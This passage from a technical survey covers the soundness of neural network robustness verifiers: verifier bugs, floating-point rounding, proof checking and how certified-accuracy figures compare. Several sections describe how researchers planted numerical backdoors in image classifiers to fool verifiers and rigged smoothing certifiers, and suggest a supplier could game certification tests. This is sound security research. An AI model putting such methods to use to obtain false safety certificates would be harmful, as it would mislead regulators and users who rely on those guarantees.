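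Verifiers have bugs too, and these can be hard to notice. If a verifier returns "holds" for a query that no other tool can settle, and no attack finds a counterexample, the answer could be right or the verifier could have a bug. SoundnessBench removes this doubt by using networks trained to contain a known counterexample that ordinary attacks fail to find. The right answer to every instance is "violated", so a single "holds" exposes an error. SoundnessBench reports finding real bugs in leading verifiers. A verifier that never returns "holds" on these instances could still be unsound on others, or could simply be answering "unknown" every time.

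### Rounding inside the checker

A verifier with no ordinary bugs can still reach a false conclusion because of rounding errors. Dániel Zombori and colleagues demonstrated this in an ICLR 2021 paper by fooling MIPVerify, a complete mixed-integer verifier. They built a network with a backdoor, a hidden part that changes its behaviour, and designed it so that numerical errors in the optimiser would keep the verifier from detecting the backdoor.

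Two members of that team later repeated the attack on more tools in Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), *No Soundness in the Real World*. It fooled MIPVerify again, as well as MN-BaB and RefinePoly, but not DeepPoly, DeepZ or the 64-bit versions of β-CROWN, which rely on bound propagation. The paper explains that only tools that use an optimiser in some form are vulnerable to this attack.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard attacked verifiers in a different way in 2021. They adjusted the brightness of a test image, and the verifier certified the new image as robust. They then found a slight perturbation of the new image that changed the network's classification. The false certificate was for the brightness-adjusted image, so the original photograph was not necessarily affected.

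Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked unmodified test images. They started with linear classifiers, for which a formula gives the exact distance to the boundary. With weights w = (1, 1) and bias b = 1, the distance from the origin is 1/√2, which no floating-point number equals exactly. If the computer rounds it up, the certified radius extends slightly past the boundary, and the classifier can assign an input in that gap to the other class.

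They searched for such inputs by moving straight towards the boundary and then trying thousands of neighbouring floating-point numbers. Because the computed distance between two inputs is also subject to rounding, they counted successes in two ways. The lenient count requires the distance computed by ordinary software to be within the certified radius, while the strict count requires the true distance to be within it.

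| Classifier | Successful attacks, lenient count | Successful attacks, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, worst of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |

With the strict count, the attack succeeded at least once on only 11 of the 45 digit classifiers. Much of the lenient count therefore comes from rounding in the measured distance rather than from incorrect certificates.

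Jin and colleagues tested neural network verifiers by moving each MNIST image towards the decision boundary in steps of 0.00001 until the predicted class changed, then checking whether a verifier would certify robustness at exactly that distance. A sound verifier should never do so. β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images on a network with a single hidden neuron, and a mixed-integer verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images on an ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden neurons.

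These rates describe the least favourable radius for each image, where the counterexample sits on the edge of the ball, and they use the lenient count. They don't measure how often a certificate is wrong at a radius chosen in advance.

Shrinking every certificate by a small safety margin does not solve the problem, because the rounding error has no fixed size. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000 on very large inputs. They recommend interval arithmetic, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The lower end of the interval is then used as the radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

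### Rounding and randomized smoothing

Jin and colleagues also attacked randomized smoothing on MNIST and reported success rates of up to 21.11%, far above the 0.1% that sampling error would allow. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this result. They suspect two problems with the method:

- Jin and colleagues appear to have taken a simple majority of noisy copies as the class of the perturbed image. If the vote there is close to one half, the majority can go the wrong way by luck, even though the ideal smoothed classifier has not changed its answer.
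- The attack refines the perturbation step by step and evaluates it each time. An attacker who tries enough candidates will eventually find one that seems to work by chance.

Neither point shows that smoothing is safe from rounding, and Voráček and Hein went on to break it in a more controlled way. Their simplest classifier takes a number x, computes (x − a) + a for a fixed number a, and answers class 1 if the result equals x exactly and class 0 otherwise. With exact arithmetic it would always answer 1. In floating-point arithmetic, the result almost always equals x if x is a plus noise, but often differs if x is some other number plus noise.

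With a = 210/255 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, practically all of the 100,000 noisy copies of a received class 1, so the procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a. This certificate is false, because the point 0 is 0.82 away and the smoothed classifier predicts class 0 there, with 46% of the noisy copies receiving class 1.

The failure goes back to Cohen and colleagues' proof, which relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. In floating-point arithmetic, adding noise to two different numbers produces somewhat different sets of results. For one pixel value, up to 99% of the results may still coincide. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If about half of them behave this way, the two images share almost no noisy copies, because the chance that a noisy copy of one could also be a noisy copy of the other is at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million.

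Voráček and Hein used this to build an image classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at a Euclidean radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which they had sorted into two broad classes. Every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could combine such a classifier with a normal network, using the rigged classifier near the known test images to obtain false certificates and the normal network everywhere else.

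Their repair rounds every noisy pixel to a coarse grid before it reaches the network, and draws the rounded values directly from a table of probabilities computed with high precision. The theorem then applies again, because the rounding is part of the base classifier. The only remaining assumption is a fair source of random bits.

The repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6 for the one-number example, which is correct. For ordinary networks, the repair makes almost no difference. On 500 CIFAR-10 test images, the certified accuracies of the original and repaired procedures differed by at most one percentage point at every radius. The original took 9.82 seconds to certify an image. The repaired procedure took 9.87 seconds when it reused the same noise for every image and 31.70 seconds when it drew fresh noise for each one. Reusing noise is valid, but it means that errors on different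 images are no longer independent.

### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect checker with exact arithmetic proves properties only of the network's mathematical definition. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness, and they reserve the term practical soundness for a guarantee that covers every output the deployed network could produce.

The two differ mainly because the result of a sum depends on the order in which the numbers are added. In single precision, (1 + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216 gives 0, while 1 + (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) gives 1. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images are processed at once. It can also vary from run to run when processor cores work in parallel.

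Interval arithmetic does not automatically account for changes in the order of addition. If a verifier adds the terms in one order and rounds outward, its interval contains the exact sum and the result a computer would get in that order, but it may not contain the result of another order. For example, adding 512 ones, then 2^53, then -2^53 in double precision gives 512. If 2^53 comes first, followed by the ones and then -2^53, rounding removes each 1 and the result is 0. A verifier that uses only the original order gets 512 and does not account for the possible result of 0.

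Szász and colleagues turned such sums into detector neurons and planted them in an MNIST network from Wong and Kolter. When a detector gives an unexpected value, the backdoor changes the network's predictions. They built two backdoors that respond to precision and three that respond to the order of addition.

One network classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. The weights and images were the same in each comparison.

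They then ran eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations, on the first 100 test images. A verifier passed if it certified none of them. Every configuration passed on the easiest order backdoor. On a harder one, only DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools built on them passed, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck, perhaps because these tools added numbers in a different order or used wider intervals. Every configuration failed on a precision backdoor and on the hardest order backdoor. They conclude that none of the tools is sound for deployed networks.

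Part of this conclusion is open to dispute. The hardest order backdoor never activated in any of the eight hardware and software set-ups they tried, so the verifiers missed a behaviour that no tested machine had produced. Szász and colleagues reply that nobody can list every order a complicated system might use, so a guarantee should cover them all. A developer who knows exactly which machine will run the network might settle for less. The precision backdoor is harder to dismiss, because most of the verifiers computed in 64 bits, while PyTorch and TensorFlow, the usual libraries for running networks, use 32 bits by default.

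Szász and colleagues do not offer a replacement, but they expect that a practical solution will have to assume a good deal about the deployment machine. If the order of operations, precision and rounding are fixed and known, bound propagation that follows them exactly is sound. If the order can vary, a verifier must compute the smallest and largest sums over all possible orders, which they suspect is NP-hard.

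### Checking the network's code directly

Another approach treats the deployed network as an ordinary program. General software verifiers already analyze floating-point arithmetic in C code, so in principle they could check the network exactly as it runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these verifiers in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

They illustrate the need with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). On real numbers it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases would therefore hold for real numbers but not for the code.

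The benchmark has 912 C programs, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The correct verdict for each is known, either because the program was built to have it or because every input was tested. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

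This is a weak result for the formal-methods community, since software verification is one of its specialities. Roughly one in five of the verdicts that the tools did reach was wrong. Manino and colleagues also found that most of the tools had improved dramatically since an earlier version of the benchmark was released in 2023. The International Competition on Software Verification added the new version to its official benchmark set with its 2026 edition.

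### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, first asked whether the certifier that he and Tobler had proved correct could still give false certificates. Its code has a machine-checked proof and computes with exact fractions, which rules out errors in the theorem, the program and the checker's arithmetic. False certificates could therefore come only from the difference between the network in exact arithmetic and the network as it runs in floating point.

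Murray searched networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found 30 false certificates for each network, at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141), a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none.

He then rigged the networks much like the example at the start of this section, adding a constant of at least a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of these, Murray found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. The rigged Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks had 204 and 370 such certified images. These are minimum counts because the search may have missed others.

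A larger Lipschitz constant would not prevent this. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical, so the floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant at all. Murray instead keeps the exact network's constant L and adds an allowance for rounding. An input is certified only if its margin, as the computer calculates it, is greater than

L × ε + (error at the input) + (largest error anywhere in the ball).

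The check needs two error terms because rounding can make the computed margin differ from the exact one at both the original and perturbed inputs. L bounds how much the exact margin can change between those inputs. A layer-by-layer calculation gives each error term by adding each layer's rounding errors to those carried over from earlier layers.

For the example network, the origin has a margin of 1, and L × ε is 0.85 at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, which leaves a slack of 0.15. Ordinary rounding errors in single precision are less than a millionth, so the certificate still holds. In the version that adds and subtracts 16,777,216, a single rounding step can introduce an error of 1, so the allowance for rounding error would exceed 0.15 and the certifier would not issue a certificate.

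The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found. The table shows how much verified accuracy it loses. The last column uses extra measurements of how far the single-precision values drift, made by running the same network in double precision before deployment.

| Data | Radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
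| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST, 62 kinds of character | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 0.1 | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The CIFAR-10 network loses more than half of its verified accuracy, while an EMNIST network with the same architecture loses less than one percentage point. Murray explains that the allowance grows with the overall size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image is large compared with the radius. The ratio of input size to radius is 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for EMNIST.

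This answers part of Szász and colleagues' criticism. The error bounds hold for any order of additions within a neuron, and the user has to state the precision in which the network will run. Computing a certificate then takes a few milliseconds on a laptop. But the method covers only fully connected layers, Euclidean distance, and activations such as ReLU that a computer can evaluate without rounding. It cannot certify anything for networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic. The theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies it does not, so the program could still have bugs. Murray checked the program's exact-arithmetic part against the outputs of the earlier, proved certifier.

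Murray and Szász's team also judge existing tools differently. Murray describes ERAN, the toolkit from ETH Zurich that includes DeepPoly, as sound for floating-point execution, while Szász and colleagues found that DeepPoly missed two of their backdoors. They differ partly because they have different guarantees in mind. ERAN's 64-bit analysis can cover a 64-bit network, but the precision backdoor changes the network's behaviour in 32 bits. ERAN's 32-bit mode for graphics processors proved almost nothing on four of the five image networks Murray tried.

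### How much doubt do the rigged cases cast?

Most of the dramatic failures required a network deliberately built to cause them. Zombori, Szász, Voráček and Hein, Tobler and Murray all planted something in the weights or wrote a classifier for the purpose. On networks trained without such tampering, the damage from rounding appears small. Murray found no false certificates at the usual radii, and the repaired smoothing procedure gave nearly the same results as the original. Rounding is therefore unlikely to cause a large error in the certified accuracy reported in a research paper whose authors trained the network themselves.

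The evidence for this is thin, though. Murray tested three modest networks, and his search could have missed counterexamples. None of these audits recalculated a large set of published results. The 36.0% in the table's CIFAR-10 row is probably right but hard to prove. Nobody has refuted it, but a certifier that allows for rounding can confirm only 27.5%.

Bugs are a greater worry for published numbers than rounding. Without an attacker, rounding changes a certificate only by a tiny amount, while a bug can produce any result, such as GloRo's 98.42%, even when no one is trying to exploit it. The GloRo bug appears when weights are small, and Tobler and colleagues triggered it on purpose, so their experiment does not show that the method's published results were wrong. Networks trained by the same method have valid certificates. For example, the 95.4% for MNIST in the table comes from a certifier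 that reproduces the outputs of one with formally verified code.

The rigged cases matter most when the network's supplier gains from the certificate. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software detected laboratory tests and lowered emissions during them. They expect regulators to ask for robustness certificates in safety-critical uses, and a supplier who knows the test images and the verifier could prepare a network to pass. A regulator would have good reason to demand a guarantee that covers the deployed network, and to choose the arithmetic and the test inputs itself.

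Both communities have published these failures. Zombori's and Szász's attacks on verifiers appeared at the machine-learning conferences ICLR and ICML. GloRo was published at ICML, and the attack on it appeared at CAV, a formal-methods conference.

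## How can someone else check a claim of robustness?

Anyone can check a verifier's "violated" answer by running the network once on the counterexample. A "holds" answer can't be checked this way because it covers infinitely many inputs. Verifiers have returned false "holds" answers because of bugs and rounding errors, so a careful user needs evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the verifier.

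A proof that a network is robust can be very long. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) note that a method for writing a short proof whenever a property holds would settle the major open problem of whether NP equals coNP, and may be impossible.

Developers of SAT solvers had the same difficulty with formulas that have no solution. Their solvers now write out a proof, and a separate program checks it. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) describes how later proof formats added hints so that the checker doesn't have to search. Checking a proof in one of these formats, LRAT, is now faster than finding it, and LRAT has a formally verified checker.

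### Multipliers that produce a contradiction

To prove that a network is robust, a verifier must show that the constraints describing a counterexample contradict each other. For linear constraints, a few numbers are enough. Take these two:

- x + 2y ≤ 2
- −3x − 6y ≤ −7

Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and adding the second cancels the left side to 0 and makes the right side 6 − 7 = −1, so any solution would make 0 ≤ −1 true. The multipliers 3 and 1 therefore prove that no solution exists, and checking them takes a few multiplications. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such nonnegative multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution.

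The multipliers need not be exact. With 2.99 instead of 3, the sum is −0.01x − 0.02y ≤ −1.02. If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the left side is at least −0.03, so the contradiction remains. Bad multipliers can make a proof fail, but a checker with sound arithmetic will not accept a false claim because of them.

### A proof tree for the example network

ReLUs are not linear, so the proof also has to record the verifier's case splits, which form a tree with a contradiction at each leaf.

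For the example network at radius 0.4, a counterexample needs a margin of at most 0, which means a1 + a2 ≥ 1. Branch and bound splits on the sign of x1 + x2, giving a tree with two leaves. In the leaf where z1 ≥ 0, z2 is at most 0, so a2 = 0 and a1 + a2 = x1 + x2. Adding the limits x1 ≤ 0.4 and x2 ≤ 0.4 gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.8, which contradicts a1 + a2 ≥ 1. The same argument with the signs reversed rules out the other leaf.

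Every multiplier here is 1 or −1. The step from z2 ≤ 0 to a2 = 0 depends on how a ReLU behaves, so no linear combination can justify it. Isac and colleagues record such steps as lemmas. Each lemma contains the rule it uses and the multipliers that prove the limit it starts from, and the checker accepts only rules on a fixed list.

More rules can shorten a proof. The sloping bound a ≤ 0.5z + 0.4, which CROWN and DeepPoly use, gives a1 + a2 ≤ 0.8 without any split, so the tree would need only one leaf. But every new rule means more checker code that users have to trust. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that one result can have several proofs, and gives a small example whose proof needs two lemmas and no splits.

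### Proofs from Marabou

Isac and colleagues added proof production to the verifier Marabou and presented the work at the formal-methods conference FMCAD. Marabou can tighten the limits on its variables many thousands of times in one run. Storing a reason for every change would take too much memory, and many changes play no part in the final contradiction. Marabou therefore keeps two lists of multipliers per variable, one for the current lower limit and one for the current upper limit. When a limit tightens, Marabou combines the existing lists into a new one that still refers directly to the constraints of the current case.

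The checker confirms that each split covers both states of a ReLU, that every lemma follows an allowed rule, and that the multipliers at each leaf produce a contradiction. It never divides, which makes its arithmetic more stable.

A version of the Marabou verifier that writes proofs was tested on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. It found that the property held in 113 of 180 queries. The proofs for those queries had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query. Writing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them was usually considerably faster than solving the original query.

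The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 of the 113 queries. Isac and colleagues gave these leaves to cvc5, a general SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, and it confirmed each one in under 20 seconds. Marabou's answers were therefore correct even though some of its proofs were not. Because cvc5 would be far too slow for a whole network, they suggest using it only for the leaves that a fast verifier handles badly.

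The 5.7% probably understates the full overhead, because Marabou ran without the bound-tightening components that could not yet produce proofs. The proofs also begin after Marabou has simplified the query, so the checker would miss an error in the simplification.

A sceptic can also doubt the checker, which was an ordinary C++ program. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This lets them prove properties of the checker and the version of Farkas' lemma that it relies on. An earlier paper, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), had already replaced floating-point arithmetic with arithmetic of unlimited precision.

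### Proving a smaller network instead

Many verifiers first replace a network with a smaller one that covers all its possible outputs. Proofs from the verifier Marabou did not support this step. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that the property holds for the small network, and the other shows that if it does, it also holds for the original.

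CORA, the zonotope verifier from Munich, builds the small network by merging neurons with similar ranges and replacing them with an interval. In the example network at radius 0.2, both hidden neurons output between 0 and 0.4. If we remove them and subtract the interval [0, 0.4] twice, the margin is between 0.2 and 1, so the network is robust at this radius and the second part of the proof has no ReLUs to split. At radius 0.4, the margin after the same merger could be as low as −0.6, so the method would have to restore neurons and try again.

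The merged network contains intervals where an ordinary network has fixed numbers, so Elboher and colleagues also show how to turn it back into a query that Marabou accepts. They expect smaller proofs, but their paper at SAIV, a symposium on AI verification, presents the method as work in progress and leaves its evaluation to future work, so no measurements of overhead or proof size are available.

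### Recording only the cases

Marabou's proof format suits how Marabou solves a query. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, NeurIPS 2025) introduces APTP, a proof format for any verifier that splits on ReLUs. For each leaf of the proof tree, an APTP proof lists only the ReLUs that the verifier fixed and their states. For the example network, it would have two entries, "first ReLU active" and "first ReLU inactive".

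The format contains no multipliers, so the checker has to find each contradiction again. It writes each leaf as a mixed-integer program and uses the commercial optimiser Gurobi to show that the program has no solution. This can still be hard, because a leaf may leave many ReLUs undecided. Proofs from NeuralSAT averaged 95 leaves with about 600 undecided ReLUs per leaf, while those from α,β-CROWN averaged 230 leaves with about 410 per leaf.

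The test of the format covered 400 true robustness claims, 25 for each of 16 networks. The networks had up to 3,920 neurons and up to 1.7 million weights. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per claim, NeuralSAT with the new checker completed 363 claims, while Marabou with its own checker completed 70. Much of this gap may come from the verifiers rather than the checkers, since NeuralSAT is faster than Marabou on such networks.

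The presentation slides contain a fairer comparison, in which both checkers worked on 54 problems that Marabou had solved. Typical times were similar, at 3 seconds for the new checker and 4 for Marabou's, but the averages were 9 and 204 seconds. (The slides print the mean and median the other way round, which is impossible with these numbers.)

The checker has about 800 lines of code, while leading verifiers have around 20,000. However, it relies on the optimiser Gurobi, and the rounding attacks of Zombori and Szász caused verifiers that use an optimiser to give wrong results. Duong and colleagues suggest running several solvers to guard against errors. They argue on paper that the algorithm is correct, and they also ran an automatic testing tool on a simplified version, assuming that Gurobi was right. The tool found no mistake, but it reached its time limit before exploring every path.

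The paper brought independently checkable proofs to a machine-learning conference and applied them to verifiers from both the formal methods and machine learning communities. The approach still falls short of what SAT researchers have achieved. Marabou's proofs include multipliers that work like the hints in SAT proofs. APTP omits them to make its proof files shorter and more widely compatible, so its checker has to compute more.

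### Proving the certifier correct

Another approach is to prove once that the certifying program is correct, so its answers need no separate proofs. Tobler and colleagues did this for Lipschitz certificates after finding the flaws in GloRo. They used Dafny, a language in which developers write a specification next to the code and an automatic prover checks that the code meets it.

The program computes a Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes once, then applies GloRo's test to every answer. Its specification requires that if it certifies a list of scores, the class cannot change within the radius of any input that produces those scores. The program therefore does not need the input itself.

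The hardest part is computing a guaranteed upper bound on each layer's operator norm. Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the operator norm. For the two-by-two identity matrix, the operator norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is 1.41. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the operator norm, so the square root of the product's Frobenius norm is also an upper bound. For the identity matrix, repeating this step lowers the bound to 1.19 after one round, 1.09 after two and 1.0002 after eleven.

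Dafny turns the program's real numbers into exact fractions, which grow longer with every multiplication. The program keeps them short by cutting them to 16 decimal places and adding an upper limit on the error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, whose estimates stay at or above the true root.

The table shows how long the Lipschitz bounds took to compute on a 2021 laptop, and how much certified accuracy the proved program lost compared with GloRo's unproved code.

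| Data | Hidden neurons | Time for the limits | Certified accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 17 minutes | 0.01 points |
| Fashion MNIST | 1,664 | 20 minutes | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,536 | 19 hours | 0.22 points |

After this one-time computation, certifying an answer takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. A branch-and-bound verifier has to start a new search for every input.

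The proof assumes some standard mathematical facts, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also treats the network as a function on real numbers, the gap that Murray later addressed. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without added constants, so it could not certify the example network, which adds 1 in its last step. On CIFAR-10, this kind of network reached 57.7% ordinary accuracy, about 30 percentage points below the most advanced Lipschitz-bounded networks.

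### Checking a certifier's design

Most verifiers are too large to prove correct line by line, but researchers can check the mathematics behind them. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, which automatically checks methods such as DeepPoly. The developer uses a small language called ConstraintFlow to describe the bounds a method keeps for each neuron and how each kind of layer updates them. ProveSound then uses an SMT solver to check whether any update could produce bounds that exclude a value the neuron can take.

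Suppose a developer enters the upper line for a ReLU as uz/(u − l) instead of u(z − l)/(u − l). With l = −0.8, u = 0.8 and z = 0.4, the faulty line gives 0.2, which is below the ReLU's output of 0.4. A solver can find such values and expose the error.

A method must be sound for every network, and there are too many to check one by one. ProveSound uses a symbolic network, with unknown weights and connections, to represent any part of a network that an update rule might apply to. A successful check therefore covers networks with any number of layers. Researchers previously wrote soundness proofs by hand, which took considerable expertise.

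ProveSound checks a method's mathematics but not the software that implements it. Widely used libraries such as ERAN contain large amounts of ordinary code, so a method that passes could still have a faulty implementation. Checking a proof from Marabou can catch a wrong answer to a particular query, whether the cause is the mathematics, a bug or rounding, but it doesn't show that the verifier is correct in general.

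### Re-running a certificate with conservative rounding

A user who has the network and the input can also recompute a certificate with the outward rounding that Jin and colleagues recommend. For the example network at radius 0.4, the lower limit on the margin might come out as 0.1999999 instead of 0.2, but the certificate is still valid because the limit is positive.

Recomputing a certificate is practical when it comes from a single pass through the network, as with interval bounds or Lipschitz limits. Recomputing a branch-and-bound result would require repeating the whole search. The list of leaves in an APTP proof could help, because a second program could compute conservative bounds for each leaf without choosing the splits again. The second program might need more splits if its bounds are looser than the verifier's.

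A separately written program gives stronger evidence than re-running the same program, which guards against rounding errors but can repeat the program's bugs. GloRo's wrong Lipschitz constants, for example, came mainly from a faulty formula, which careful rounding would not have corrected.

### What can be audited in a smoothing certificate?

These proof formats don't cover randomized smoothing, because proving the exact vote would mean analysing the network over the whole input space, which smoothing is designed to avoid. The evidence is a random sample, so an auditor has to check it statistically.

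Suppose a supplier publishes the noise level, the number of votes and the random seed, the number that determines which noise the program draws. The auditor can check the certificate in several ways:

- **Recompute the radius from the votes.** This catches errors in the formula but trusts the vote count.
- **Repeat the run with the same seed.** This can expose an invented count, but the supplier may have tried many seeds and published the best. For the example network, this would gain little, since even a million tries would raise the certified radius only from about 0.495 to about 0.507.
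- **Draw new noise.** The new certificate does not depend on the supplier's honesty or luck and has its own failure probability of 0.1%. It takes as much computation as the original.

An auditor can also test the supplier's claim directly by drawing new noise. For the example network, the original certificate relies on the true share being at least 0.839. If it is, the chance of getting fewer than 83,500 votes from another 100,000 noisy copies is less than one in a thousand.

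Sampling again would not expose the rigged classifier of Voráček and Hein, because its votes are genuine and the fault is in how the computer adds noise. The auditor therefore also has to inspect the code that generates the noise and confirm that the network receives only values rounded to the coarse grid. The code must also use separate samples to choose the class and to count its votes.

Even a counterexample is harder to check for a smoothed classifier, because the class at the changed input is also a majority vote over noisy copies, and a close vote may take a very large number of copies to settle.

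## Why can the two sides' headline numbers not be compared directly?

Papers on certified training and smoothing usually report the share of test images that a method could certify. Papers on verifiers usually report how many queries a tool settled and how long it took. Both results often appear as percentages, but they count different outcomes and divide by different totals, so they cannot be compared directly even when everyone trusts the individual proofs.

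### One test set, two headlines

Suppose we test a network on 1,000 images at a fixed radius. It classifies 800 of them correctly. Attacks find adversarial examples for 200 of the 800, and a fast method such as CROWN proves 450 of the rest robust. A complete verifier then works on the remaining 150, with a time limit for each. It proves 90 robust, finds counterexamples for 20 and runs out of time on 40.

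| Final outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified | 200 |
| Classified correctly, counterexample found | 220 |
| Classified correctly, proved robust | 540 |
| Classified correctly, undecided | 40 |

A machine-learning paper would report that certified accuracy rose from 45% to 54%, because 540 of the 1,000 images now have a proof instead of 450. A verification paper that used the 150 difficult images as its benchmark would report that the verifier solved 110 of them, or 73%. If the benchmark were all 800 correctly classified images, the figure would be 95%, because attacks and quickly computed bounds settle 650 of them before the verifier starts.

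None of these numbers is the share of images on which the network is both correct and robust. That share is between 54% and 58%, depending on how many of the 40 undecided images are robust. The 20 counterexamples did not change certified accuracy, but they lowered the upper limit from 60% to 58%.

### Certified accuracy

At a radius ε,

certified accuracy = (images classified correctly and proved robust at ε) / (all test images).

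Brau and colleagues distinguish certified accuracy from robust accuracy, the probability that the network classifies an input correctly and is robust there. Robust accuracy usually can't be computed exactly, because that would take a complete verifier that always finishes. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on it, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

Certified accuracy goes up when a network becomes more accurate, more robust or easier to verify, and also when the verifier improves or gets more time. From the final figure alone, a reader can't tell which of these happened, or whether the uncertified images are vulnerable or merely unproved.

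This can affect which network looks best. For a new benchmark in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six networks with MTL-IBP, which mixes an attack loss with an interval loss. He then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows Ladner and colleagues' results for two CIFAR-10 networks at a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. The last column gives the possible range of robust accuracy, from the certified accuracy to the certified accuracy plus the timeouts.

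| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| A wider CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

CNN-7's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wider network's. The wider network could still be the more robust of the two, because the verifier was inconclusive on more than twice as many of its images.

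The size of the test set also affects how precise the numbers are. A certified accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points when measured on 500 images, and about 1 point on 10,000. Papers often certify only a few hundred images because each one takes a long time, so a lead of one or two points may be due to chance.

### Instances solved

Verification papers usually count

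solved rate = (instances proved + instances refuted within the time limit) / (all instances).

A counterexample counts as much as a proof, so the solved rate says very little about how robust the networks are.

Two sets of image classifiers from the 2026 competition illustrate this. The best tools solved 84% of the 180 instances in one set, and the best tool solved 80% of the 200 in the other. The rates are close, but the first comes from 25 proofs and 127 counterexamples, and the second from 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples.

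The solved rate also doesn't reflect ordinary accuracy, because robustness benchmarks normally leave out the images that the network misclassifies. If a network labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat, a verifier can easily prove it robust on all the images it classifies correctly. The solved rate would be 100%, while the network's certified accuracy would be 10%.

### Cactus plots and running times

A cactus plot shows how many instances a tool solves within a given time limit. To draw one, we sort the tool's solved instances from fastest to slowest and plot the running time of the kth instance against k. A curve that extends further to the right means the tool solved more instances, and a lower curve means it was faster. The plot is more informative than a single solved rate because readers can also compare the tools at shorter time limits.

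The curves don't show which instances each tool solved. Two tools with identical curves may have solved different ones, and one may have produced mostly proofs and the other mostly counterexamples.

Mean running time depends heavily on how a paper treats the instances a tool fails to solve. Suppose the time limit is 100 seconds and the benchmark is the 150 difficult images. Tool A solves 110 of them in 20 seconds each, and tool B solves 80 in 5 seconds each. If we average over solved instances only, B is four times as fast. If we count each unsolved instance as 100 seconds, A averages 41 seconds and B averages 49.

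Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, report a typical evaluation from the verification side. Ordinary branch and bound computes new bounds after every split. Their method fixes several ReLUs at once, checks whether the new bounds prove the case, and then searches for the earliest split that would have been enough. They tested it on 500 problems for five fixed networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The better version cut α,β-CROWN's average time by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. On individual problems, the change ranged from 44.7% less time to 16.7% more.

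The same version solved 385 problems and α,β-CROWN solved 371. Nine of the 14 extra answers were proofs, and the rest were counterexamples. The paper doesn't report how much the method raises certified accuracy, which a machine-learning reader would want to know. The experiments ran on eight CPU cores, and Ren and colleagues leave the use of GPUs to future work. Since α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from GPUs, the savings may not carry over to the hardware people normally run it on.

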